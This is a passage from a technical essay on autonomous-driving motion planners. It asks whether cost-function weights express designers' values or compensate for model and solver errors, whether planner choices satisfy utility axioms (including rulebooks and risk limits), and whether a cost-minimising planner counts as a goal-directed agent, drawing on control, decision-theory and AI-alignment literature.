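In *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, Gros and Zanon (2019) proved a more general result about errors in the planner's model. MPC with a wrong model can still produce the optimal policy (the best action in every state), but engineers have to alter both the terminal cost and the stage cost, which applies at each step of the plan.

Let L(s, a) be the true stage cost of taking action a in state s. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards in the real world. The best action minimises

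Q(s, a) = L(s, a) + γE_real[V(next state)],

where E_real is the average over what may really happen next and γ is the discount factor. A planner with a wrong model averages over the wrong next states, so Gros and Zanon replace L with

L̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE_model[V(next state)].

If the terminal cost is V, a one-step plan has a total cost of L̂ + γE_model[V], which equals Q. The model's error cancels out, and the planner chooses the best action. Repeating the argument step by step proves the same for longer plans. Substituting the definition of Q shows what the new stage cost contains:

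L̂ = L + γ(E_real[V] − E_model[V]).

The added part is the amount by which the model underestimates future costs, so it is zero if the model is accurate. Unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change the planner's choices.

One of their numerical examples can describe a car's position in its lane. Let s be the distance from the lane centre and a the sideways correction at each step, both in metres, with no discounting. In reality, the next distance is s + a. The true stage cost is s² + 2a², V(s) is 2s², and the best rule is a = −s/2, which halves the distance at each step. The planner's model wrongly predicts 2s + a, as if the distance doubled whenever the car did nothing. With the true stage cost, a one-step plan minimises s² + 2a² + 2(2s + a)², which gives a = −s, twice the right correction. The altered stage cost is

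s² + 2a² + 2(s + a)² − 2(2s + a)² = −5s² − 4sa + 2a².

With this cost, the planner derives the correct rule, a = −s/2, from the wrong model. But the weight on s² has gone from 1 to −5, so anyone who read it as a preference would think the designers wanted the car away from the lane centre. For a one-step plan, an engineer could get the same rule more simply by raising the weight on a² from 2 to 6. The increase would only compensate for a model that exaggerates drift, although it would look like a strong preference for gentle steering.

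The theorem has demanding conditions. The expected value of V must stay finite when the model simulates the best policy, which fails if, for example, the model wrongly predicts that the best manoeuvre would break a hard constraint. The terminal cost must also be V, unless the horizon is so long that the terminal cost stops mattering. The lane example doesn't qualify for that exception, because its model predicts that the distance will grow by half at each step under the best rule.

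The cost function must also be flexible enough to represent L̂. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that in most non-trivial practical cases, no parameter setting achieves this. Calculating L̂ also requires knowing how the real system behaves, so they use reinforcement learning to find an approximate correction. An engineer tuning a dozen weights on fixed terms can likewise expect only a rough correction. The theorem still shows that when the model is wrong, the best cost function to program may differ from the true one.

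Engineers can also keep the true cost function and adjust the model. In *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024) worked out which models then lead MPC to the best action. Any action that is worse than the best one in reality must also come out worse in the model. The model that fits the data best may fail this condition. For example, if a cyclist is about to swerve and is equally likely to go left or right, a model that predicts the average position wrongly puts the cyclist straight ahead. In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) give conditions for predictive models in general. Engineers can therefore build the same caution into either the predictions or the cost function, as with probability and severity.

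### Weights learned together with predictions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, trained a predictor and a planner's weights together on 10,156 scenes of real urban driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A neural network predicts how other road users will move, and an optimiser plans the car's next five seconds. Training adjusts the network and seven of the nine weights to bring the plan closer to what the human driver did. The researchers fixed the other two weights, on safe distance and red lights, at 10 because they regarded these as constraints.

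The planner squares each weighted term, so halving a weight reduces its term's contribution to a quarter. The last column shows how much each term's contribution changed for the same trajectory.

| Cost term | Hand-tuned weight | Learned weight | Contribution, learned ÷ hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the speed limit | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.69 |
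| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.96 |
| Steering rate | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Distance from lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Heading error | 5 | 3.23 | 0.42 |
| Red lights | 10 | 10 (fixed) | 1 |
| Safe distance | 10 | 10 (fixed) | 1 |

Huang and colleagues compared the hand-tuned and learned weights in closed-loop simulations of 100 recorded 15-second scenes. The car collided or left its route in 13 scenes with the hand-tuned weights and in 5 with the learned weights. Its average distance from the human driver's position fell from 5.9 to 4.1 metres. The evidence for safer driving is modest, because the difference is only eight scenes and the other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. Part of the improvement may come from safety counting for more relative to speed, since the speed weight fell while the safety weight stayed at 10.

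The researchers describe the learned weights as generally reasonable from a human driver's point of view, since following the route matters most. But they warn that the cost terms have different scales, and that training balances these scales to make the optimisation easier. The weights may therefore not reflect those in human driving, and the researchers consider them unsuitable for other frameworks. The solver is a likely reason the weights depend on the framework. To save time, the researchers allowed it only two rounds of improvement during training but up to 50 in testing, so the weights had to work for a solver that stopped early.

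Some of the system's caution also comes from its predictions. In one scene, the network predicts that a cyclist may move in front of the car, and the car slows down, as the human driver did, but the cyclist never moves in front. Huang and colleagues compare such predictions to a driver's beliefs rather than to an exact forecast. With a more accurate predictor, the car might lose this caution unless someone also changed the cost function.

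### Can access to the code separate flaws from goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's flaws from its goals. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into behaviour, including all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

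Consider a car that passes cyclists with a wide gap. At least three explanations fit its driving perfectly:

- It has a competent planner and a cost function that penalises closeness.
- It has a planner that ignores the cost function and always passes wide.
- It has a planner that always picks the worst option, and a cost function with every sign reversed.

Watching the car on more roads can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same driving everywhere. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program's length, and a planner that ignores its reward function needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable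 is longer because it has to specify many detailed biases. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't provide, about what counts as a goal or as approximately rational behaviour.

Nobody can read a person's planning directly, but an engineer can inspect a car's code and see whether it minimises a weighted sum. If it does, the planner isn't ignoring its costs. Whether the planner is described as minimising a cost or maximising its negative doesn't matter, because the two are the same calculation. The engineer can therefore tell from the code what the planner minimises, but not how much of a weight of 10,000 reflects value and how much corrects for the planner's own errors.

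Engineers can learn more by combining the code with measurements. They can compare predicted probabilities with how often the events happen, or check a plan against one from a slower, more thorough solver. In the lane example, someone with the altered cost function, the terminal cost, the planner's model and an accurate model of the car could undo the correction. Adding 2(2s + a)² to the altered cost and subtracting 2(s + a)² gives the true stage cost, s² + 2a².

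This calculation recovers the designers' values only if their correction for the planner's error was exact and the car drives as they wanted. If they had corrected only half of the error, it would give the wrong values. The claim that they got it right is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It may be reasonable for a particular team, but it has to be based on knowledge of that team, because the code doesn't show whether it is true.

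### The retuning test

A more practical test is to change the planner's predictor, horizon or solver while people's wishes stay the same. If the weight is a calibration setting, one would expect it to have to change too. In the pedestrian example, correcting the predictor means reducing the weight to a tenth of its previous value. In the overtaking example, extending the horizon from 5 to 10 seconds reduces the minimum weight from 1.33 to 0.5.

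The preferences held fixed must concern results, such as delays and injuries, because the best way of driving may change even when people's values don't. For example, a car with better predictions can pass closer at the same risk. The tester also has to check that the old weight performs worse after the upgrade. Many weightings can produce the same driving, so an automatic tuner may return a different weight when the old one would have worked just as well. For the same reason, a weight that needs no change after one upgrade may still contain a correction for the planner's errors.

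Gros and Zanon came close to running this test on a simulated industrial evaporator. They kept the economic objective fixed and used reinforcement learning to adjust the controller. Learning changed the controller's parameters and improved the cost by about 7% when the simulated plant varied randomly in ways the controller's model left out, but it left the parameters essentially unchanged when the plant behaved exactly as the model predicted. One would expect both results if the changes corrected for model error. But learning also adjusted the constraints and a constant in the model, so the results don't isolate the effect of the cost weights.

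The evidence for cars is less direct. Jain and colleagues held the true cost function fixed, added a simulated crosswind that the planner's model left out, and searched for new weights. The new weights performed about as well as those they had found without wind. But they reported only the driving costs and did not compare the two sets of weights. A full test would also require repairing each fault in turn and checking whether the best weights moved closer to the true ones.

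The test may present a false choice, because a weight can be part preference and part correction. In the pedestrian example, the weight of 10,000 is a value of 1,000 multiplied by a correction of 10. If a new predictor predicts half of the true risk instead of a tenth, the weight should fall to 2,000, which still includes a correction of 2. If the engineers know that the new predictor still underestimates the risk, they can conclude that the value is below 2,000, but they can find the exact value only by measuring or removing the remaining error.

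The objection is correct, and it limits what the test can establish. If a weight has to change, it contains a correction, but the rest of the weight may include corrections for faults that nobody has altered. A correction can also add a new term instead of multiplying a value by a simple factor. In the lane example, it added −4sa, which doesn't correspond to any of the original weights.

Engineers can make the two parts easier to tell apart by storing them separately. Quirynen, Berntorp and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Obstacle Detection and Avoidance in Motion Planning and Predictive Control*, did this for small robot cars. One program plans a path about once a second and estimates how uncertain each part of it is. Another steers the car, recalculating every 25 milliseconds with a weight on deviations from the path of

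weight = nominal weight / variance,

where the variance measures the uncertainty and has a minimum value so that the weight can't become extremely large. If the standard deviation of the planned position doubles from 10 to 20 cm, the weight falls to a quarter, and the car can stray further from the path to avoid an obstacle.

The correction from the variance updates automatically while the nominal weight stays fixed, so an engineer may not need to change the nominal weight if the path planner becomes more accurate and its variance estimates are reliable. But the nominal weight isn't necessarily a pure preference, because an engineer can still tune it to compensate for faults that the variance doesn't measure.

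## Do the planner's choices obey the axioms of utility theory?

A planner's weights may mix preferences with corrections for its own errors, and its choices may still be consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. Decision theorists express the necessary consistency as axioms, which are conditions on choices and don't mention weights or code. Five of them matter here:

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
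- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence of other options: the choice between A and B doesn't depend on whether C is also available.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A or C is better than one that gives B or C with the same probabilities.

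A chooser who satisfies the first three axioms on a finite list of options has an ordinal utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about gambles also requires the last two axioms.

### One cycle with a fixed cost function

A planner that calculates J exactly and picks the candidate with the lowest value satisfies the first three axioms. Any two values of J can be compared, and if 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 9, then 6 is less than 9. The wide pass around the cyclist has a J of 6 whether or not the tight pass is on the list. If the planner minimises the average of J over the possible outcomes, it also satisfies continuity and independence.

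Satisfying the axioms is weak evidence that J represents anyone's values. If an engineer replaced J with a table that gave every trajectory a fixed random number, the car would drive terribly, but its choices would satisfy the same axioms. The axioms are informative only when one compares choices across different cycles, situations and lists of candidates.

The usual argument for caring about the axioms is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money. Similarly, a car that changes lanes and then changes back can lose time and comfort with each change.

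### When a third option changes the choice

Engineers often rescale cost terms to make them comparable, and this can make the choice between two trajectories depend on whether a third is among the candidates. For example, a planner might give delay a weight of 0.6 and jerk a weight of 0.4, and rescale each term so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

| Candidate (delay, jerk) | Cost with A and B only | Cost with C added |
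|---|---|---|
| A (0, 4) | 0.6×0 + 0.4×1 = 0.4 | 0.6×0 + 0.4×1 = 0.4 |
| B (4, 0) | 0.6×1 + 0.4×0 = 0.6 | 0.6×0.2 + 0.4×0 = 0.12 |
| C (20, 4) | – | 0.6×1 + 0.4×1 = 1 |

C is worse than B on both terms and has the same jerk as A with more delay, so the car would never drive it. But adding C changes the planner's choice from A to B, because it stretches the range of delays from 4 to 20. Before C was added, a point of delay was as bad as 1.5 points of jerk. Now it is as bad as 0.3 points, although the weights haven't changed.

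With three terms, this rescaling can also break transitivity. Suppose the weights on delay, jerk and closeness are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the candidates are X (0, 1, 2), Y (1, 2, 0) and Z (2, 0, 1). If the planner compares them two at a time, it chooses X over Y (a cost of 0.3 against 0.7), Y over Z (0.3 against 0.7), and Z over X (0.4 against 0.6).

The documentation for Autoware's trajectory ranker mentions both a normalisation step across the candidates and a fixed maximum for each metric. Only normalising across the candidates allows a third trajectory to reverse the ranking of the other two. With fixed maximums of 20 and 4 in the example, A has a cost of 0.4 and B has a cost of 0.12 whether or not C is present. The documentation doesn't make clear which method sets the scores, but a developer could find out by scoring the same two trajectories with and without a third.

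The answer affects how the car drives because the node described in Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Adapter* forwards the candidate with the highest score. If the ranker rescales scores across candidates, adding a generator that makes poor proposals could change which good proposal the car follows.

### Choices that depend on the previous plan

Penalties for changing plans make a planner's choice depend on its earlier choices. Elsner's formula for the golf-car planner's consistency cost multiplies a weight by the average sideways distance between a candidate trajectory and the previously chosen one, over the stretch of road they share. The planner in *Barrier-Enhanced Parallel Homotopic Trajectory Optimization for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead checks whether the target lane changes between consecutive decisions.

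Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide road. Passing it on the left costs 10, passing on the right costs 10.5, and changing sides adds 1. For a car that had planned to pass on the left, the left costs 10 and the right 11.5, so it passes on the left. For a car that had planned to pass on the right, the left costs 11 and the right 10.5, so it passes on the right. The two cars choose differently even though they face the same road with the same options.

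Engineers add the penalty because, without it, a little sensor noise could change which side has the lower cost from one cycle to the next, and the car would waver while driving towards the van. The penalty also ensures that no series of switches can return to the original plan as long as the other costs stay fixed, because each switch has to lower the rest of the cost by more than 1.

But if the car counts as indifferent between two routes whenever it wouldn't switch from either one to the other, its indifference isn't transitive. With three routes costing 10, 10.8 and 11.6, the car won't switch from 11.6 to 10.8 or from 10.8 to 10, because a gain of 0.8 is too small. It will switch from 11.6 to 10, because that gains 1.6.

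A solver that gets stuck in a local minimum can produce the same dependence on history without a switching penalty. If it starts from a previous plan to pass on the left at a cost of 11, it may never find the route on the right that costs 10. The cost function ranks the routes consistently, but the car's choices don't follow the ranking. Recordings alone may not show whether a car has a switching penalty or a weak solver, but an engineer with the code can check by restarting the solver from different plans.

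Weights that change with the driving situation can do more harm, because each set has its own ranking. Suppose a planner uses one set of weights in the right-hand lane, under which the right lane costs 7 and the left lane costs 5. In the left-hand lane it uses another set, under which the left lane costs 8 and the right lane costs 6. Changing lanes adds 1. The car moves left because that costs 6 and staying costs 7, then moves back because that costs 7 and staying now costs 8. Each round trip incurs the cost of two lane changes for no gain, as in a money pump. A minimum time between lane changes would slow the cycle but wouldn't remove the conflict between the rankings.

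Changing weights don't always break the axioms. Elsner describes a planner from 2016 that normally penalises driving below the cruising speed. If the car is accelerating while more than 30 cm from the lane centre, a penalty on forward acceleration replaces this one. The condition applies to each moment of the planned trajectory, so every trajectory still has a single cost that doesn't depend on the alternatives or on earlier plans. The ranking is consistent but can be strange. A slow car that is accelerating gently is penalised for its low speed at 29 cm from the centre but not at 31 cm, so a trajectory further off-centre can have a lower cost.

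The time decay in Autoware's ranker could cause a different kind of inconsistency, because developers can set it separately for each metric. Suppose the weight on discomfort halves with each second into the future, while the weight on closeness stays the same. A swerve adds 6 points of discomfort and removes 2 points of closeness. When the swerve is three seconds away, its discomfort counts as 0.75, which is less than 2, so the planner includes it. When the swerve is one second away, its discomfort counts as 3, which is more than 2, so the planner drops it, although nothing on the road has changed. If both weights decayed at the same rate, the planner would never have planned the swerve.

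### Rules that leave some outcomes unranked

Some engineers rank their concerns by priority instead of giving each one a weight. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, some of which have priority over others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule of higher priority.

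In one of their examples, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. A 1 means that the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and the rule on length has the lowest. The rules on closeness and lane keeping rank between those two, and neither has priority over the other. Trajectories b and d are both better than a, and c is better than d. But b and c can't be compared, because each breaks a rule that the other obeys, and no higher rule favours either. The rulebook therefore violates the completeness axiom.

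Being unable to compare b and c differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose the car finds a slightly shorter version of b, which is better than b. If b and c were equally good, the shorter version would also be better than c, but under the rulebook it and c still can't be compared. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared.

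The rulebook satisfies transitivity. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Then x does worse than y on that rule, or y does worse than z. In either case, the one that does worse must do better in the same comparison on a higher-priority rule. If the other comparison cancels this advantage, the one that does worse there must do better on a still higher rule. There are finitely many rules, so the process ends at one on which x does better than z.

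A car still has to choose between b and c. According to Censi and colleagues, developers add priorities until the order is complete. If lane keeping has priority over closeness, b is best, and if closeness has priority, c is best. If the choice were left open while driving, the car could switch from the shorter version of b to c and then from c to b. It would end up with a worse trajectory than it started with, even though its rulebook ranks neither switch as a change for the worse.

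*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes an ordinary weighted sum as a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank. However, under Censi and colleagues' definition, when two rules have equal rank, x is at least as good as y only if x does at least as well on both. Any positive weights are compatible with that ranking, so when developers choose particular weights, they add a judgment about how to trade one rule against the other that the equal ranking didn't contain.

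Priorities can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules to better match recorded human preferences over trajectories. Each resulting rulebook is transitive, but a car that changes rulebooks as it drives could still go back and forth between two lanes.

### Strict priority has no utility function

When every rule has a definite place in the order, the ranking is lexicographic: the first rule decides unless the outcomes tie on it, then the second decides, and so on. Censi and colleagues tested such a priority on a Renault Zoe by feeding its planner false data in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at up to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. With one rule against all collisions, the car planned to swerve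 into the vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault had priority, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving against the traffic.

A lexicographic ranking can be complete and transitive and still have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in the 1950s for rankings over continuous quantities. Suppose closeness has strict priority over delay, and some utility function u represents the ranking. For each value x of closeness, a delay of 0 is better than a delay of 1, so u(x, 0) is greater than u(x, 1), and the interval between them contains a fraction. Less closeness is better whatever the delay, so the intervals for different values of x don't overlap, and each contains a different fraction. There would then have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which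 is impossible because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers.

One can reply that a planner compares only finitely many trajectories, and on a finite set a large enough weight reproduces the ranking. If the weight on delay is 1, delays differ by at most 30 seconds, and unequal closeness values differ by at least 0.1, any closeness weight above 300 is large enough. If closeness can differ by as little as 0.001, the weight must exceed 30,000.

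This reply works for any given list, but *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general no finite ratio between successive weights makes the weighted sum rank every pair of trajectories correctly. A large enough ratio works for any one pair, but how large it must be depends on the pair. Very large ratios also make solvers numerically unstable, and starting with them can prevent the lower-priority rules from guiding the search. The paper's algorithm therefore raises the ratios gradually while the solver runs. In a driving case study, it did better than optimising the rules one at a time.

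Like the weight on an exact penalty, a weight chosen this way only has to be large enough, so it isn't an exchange rate.

Gu and colleagues' planner handles strict priority differently. Its features, in order of priority, are the distances to stationary and moving objects, sideways and forward acceleration, and the deviations in speed and position from a reference trajectory. Continuous measurements almost never tie, so the first feature would decide nearly every choice if the planner compared exact values. The planner therefore sorts each measurement into buckets and treats values in the same bucket as equal. Larger buckets make a feature matter less. If two trajectories fall into the same buckets on every feature, the planner compares their actual values on the higher-priority feature.

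If the buckets are half a metre wide with an edge at 2 metres, gaps of 1.99 and 2.01 metres fall into different buckets, and this 2 cm difference outweighs any difference in comfort. Gaps of 1.51 and 1.99 metres, however, count as equal. Treating gaps as equal whenever they differ by less than half a metre would avoid these fixed edges but break transitivity. Suppose three trajectories have gaps of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 metres, and each is smoother than the one before. The second then beats the first and the third beats the second on comfort, but the first beats the third on its gap.

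Fixed buckets avoid this cycle, and they also let a utility function represent the ranking by buckets. If each of the six features has three buckets, numbered 0 to 2, weights of 243, 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1 on the bucket numbers reproduce the ranking exactly, because the weighted sum is the base-3 number whose digits are the bucket numbers.

### Limits on risk

Strict priority causes more trouble when outcomes are uncertain, because it violates the continuity axiom. Suppose a planner minimises the probability of a crash first and delay second. It will choose a plan with an hour's delay and no crash risk over a faster plan with a one-in-a-billion risk. It also ranks a safe pass that takes 2 seconds above a 7-second wait behind a cyclist, and the wait above a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the pass and the crash to be exactly as good as waiting, but no such gamble exists, because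 any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than waiting.

Engineers can tolerate small risks with a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad event. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) builds such limits into rulebooks. Each rule has a risk measure, such as the expected or worst-case violation, and a threshold. Only risk above the threshold counts as a violation, so lower-priority rules can decide between trajectories whose risks are all acceptable. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting ranking is transitive. The proof doesn't cover independence, which a threshold can violate.

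Suppose the planner discards any plan with a crash probability above 1%, a limit far too lax for a real car, and minimises delay among the rest. Pulling out takes 2 seconds and has a 2% chance of a crash, while following takes 7 seconds and has no crash risk, so the planner follows. Now suppose a traffic light ahead has a 50% chance of turning red, in which case the car stops safely under either plan. Planning to pull out if the light stays green has a crash probability of 1%, so the planner now allows that plan and chooses it for its shorter delay. The possible red light reverses the choice even though it affects both plans equally.

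A planner that minimised expected cost would make the same choice in both cases, because the red light halves the difference in expected cost between the two plans without changing its sign.

The reversal also affects closed-loop behaviour. Before the light is known, the best plan is to pull out if it stays green. Once it has stayed green, the risk of pulling out is 2%, the constraint forbids it, and the car abandons its plan. One could defend the constraint as a regulator's reasonable limit on the total risk of a trip, since a red light uses up none of that allowance. But then the planner must track the allowance over the whole trip instead of applying the limit afresh to each plan.

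Measures of tail risk have a similar problem. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is roughly the average cost in the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. If following always costs 5, and pulling out has a 10% chance of costing 8 and otherwise costs nothing, then following has a CVaR of 5 and pulling out has a CVaR of 8, so a planner that minimizes CVaR follows. If there is also a 50% chance of a red light that makes both plans cost nothing, following still has a CVaR of 5. But pulling out now costs 8 in only 5% of cases, so its average cost over the worst 10% is 4, and the planner pulls out.

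### Describing outcomes more finely

A defender of the utility reading can remove many of these violations by describing the outcomes in more detail. On this view, the two cars that approached the van faced different options. One chose between continuing on the left and switching to the right, and the other between continuing on the right and switching to the left. A utility function over these four outcomes represents both choices. Similarly, "A when only B was available" and "A when B and C were available" can count as different outcomes, so the reversal caused by rescaling is no longer inconsistent. Even the planner that broke independence can have a utility function if an outcome includes the risks the car took to reach it.

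Each detail added to the description of outcomes allows more behaviour to fit a utility function, so the theory predicts less. With three options, there are three pairs and one set of all three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choices. Only six of these fit a fixed strict ranking, but all 24 fit if the description of each outcome includes the set it was chosen from. With four options, a fixed ranking allows 24 of 20,736 patterns, and the finer description again allows all of them. With enough detail, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

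A more limited repair still makes some predictions. The switching penalty adds one fact about the past and one weight, and it predicts that on any road where changing sides adds 1 to the cost, the car will change sides when the other side is better by more than 1. Recordings of a few more drives could refute this. The added detail also matters to passengers, who feel the car change course. Including the rejected candidates in the description is harder to justify. In the rescaling example, trajectory C reverses the choice between A and B, but whether C was on the list doesn't affect anyone in or near the car.

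## Does having a cost function make the planner an agent with goals?

A program can rank its options with perfect consistency and still have no goals. A travel website that sorts flights by price obeys the axioms, but nobody thinks it cares about money. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

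*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tools and agents. Under these definitions, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then shows a person the result, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

By these definitions, the cost function doesn't determine whether a motion planner is a tool or an agent. The same software, with the same weights, is a tool when it displays the lowest-cost trajectory to a human driver and an agent when it controls the steering and brakes. This is a very weak sense of "agent", since a washing machine that calculates the cheapest hour to run and then starts itself would also qualify.

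### What the solver minimises

Another argument against attributing goals to the planner applies even when the car drives itself:

1. The solver looks for the x that gives the lowest value of a function f(x), where x is a list of numbers describing a trajectory.
2. This function scores a simulation. It has the form f(x) = score(simulate(x)), where the simulation predicts what will happen if the car follows x.
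3. In debates about what AI agents might do, a utility function usually ranks states of the real world, such as how many people get hurt.
4. A solver can minimise a function of a simulation without any concern for the real world.
5. So the fact that the solver minimises f is no reason to think it has a goal in the real world.

A cannonball fired over level ground in a vacuum hits a target at distance R if the barrel's elevation θ satisfies sin 2θ = gR/v², where v is the muzzle speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Solving this equation for θ minimises the distance between the landing point and the target, but the equation has no goals. On this view, a trajectory solver does a harder calculation of the same kind.

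The difference between the simulation and the world matters when perception fails. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the closeness term is zero for every trajectory, and the solver may minimise its function perfectly yet return a trajectory that runs the cyclist over. But steering so that a van hides the cyclist from the sensors does not lower the function's value, as long as the simulation predicts where the cyclist will be rather than what the sensors will detect.

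A good reply to this argument is that "wanting" has a much clearer meaning for a system built to maximise a function than for, say, a neural network. In the cyclist example, the planner "wants" the wide pass more than the tight one because the wide pass has a cost of 6 and the tight one has a cost of 9. A more general AI system would need a far more complicated function, but the meaning would be just as clear.

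If step 4 rules out goals for anything that acts on a representation of the world, it also rules them out for people. But a driver who misjudges a distance and passes a cyclist too closely may still have wanted to leave a safe gap. The driver's response to the mistake is evidence of this. Suppose a badly fitted camera makes every gap look 30 cm wider than it is. A driver who learned of the fault would leave more room or have the camera repaired. A planner with cost terms only for delay, discomfort and closeness has no term for the accuracy of its input, so it would plan the same trajectories until somebody corrected that input.

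On the literal reading, the planner therefore has preferences in a clear sense, but only among simulated trajectories. These preferences lead to wide gaps on the road only if perception, prediction and control keep the simulation close to reality.

### Any driving maximises some utility function

The as-if reading needs only the car's behaviour, so it doesn't matter what the solver minimises. But without further restrictions it is true of everything. Rohin Shah demonstrated this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) with a simple construction. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for which action to take after every possible history. Let h be a history and a an action, and define

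U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy for 100 steps scores 100, and departing from it even once scores at most 99, so the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is. A car that brakes at green lights and accelerates at red ones maximises such a function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". The construction describes outcomes as finely as possible, because each outcome includes the whole history and the action itself.

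Knowing that a car behaves as if it maximises some utility function doesn't show that the car has goals, since the twitching robot behaves that way too. It also doesn't help anyone predict the car, because they would already need to know what the car would do in every situation to write down the function.

Shah makes an exception for systems that maximise an explicitly represented utility function. He expects these to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be relatively simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. A planner that minimises a weighted sum is such a system, so his argument weakens the literal reading less than it weakens the as-if reading.

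A simple utility function does not always indicate a goal, though. "One point for every twitch" is very simple, and so is a penalty on changing lanes, but it is a stretch to call avoiding lane changes a goal.

### Restricting the utility functions

Suppose a car faces 20 situations with two candidate trajectories in each. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of choices, and Shah's construction produces a utility function that fits each one, so the as-if reading rules none of them out. It can rule some out if its defender says in advance which utility functions are allowed.

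A weighted sum of three given cost terms fits far fewer patterns of choices. The boundaries from N situations divide the space of weights into at most N² − N + 2 regions, which is 382 when N is 20. Leaving ties aside, more than 99.9% of the possible patterns would refute the claim that the car minimises some weighted sum of those terms. Kalman's restrictions on the cost function likewise made it possible for a control law to fail the test.

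*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a proposal by Orseau and colleagues that a system is an agent if an objective function allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Listing the 20 choices takes 20 bits. If a weighted sum of known cost terms fits them, they form one of at most 382 patterns, and specifying which one takes only 9 bits.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this method fails when there are few possible behaviours. With three situations, the formula gives eight regions for eight patterns, so the weighted sum saves nothing. The method also considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is optimal for blocking the flow, but isn't trying to block it.

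A short description of a planner's behaviour may not refer to anything people would recognise as a goal. For a learned planner, someone might find a compact function of the neural network's internal activations that is lowest at whatever the network outputs. Such a function would compress the car's behaviour without showing how the car trades delay against a cyclist's safety.

### Goals as a way of predicting the car

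The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for whether a system has goals is whether attributing goals to it helps to predict its behavior, an approach he calls the intentional stance. A pedestrian at a crossing who assumes that the car is trying not to hit anyone will usually predict correctly that it will stop. An engineer with the code and the sensor data can make the prediction without that assumption by running the planner.

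*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of Dennett's idea. For a given utility function, it considers choosers with every level of competence at maximising that function, each otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the most predictive of these choosers predicts the system's actual choices than pure chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse has to go left or right to find some cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

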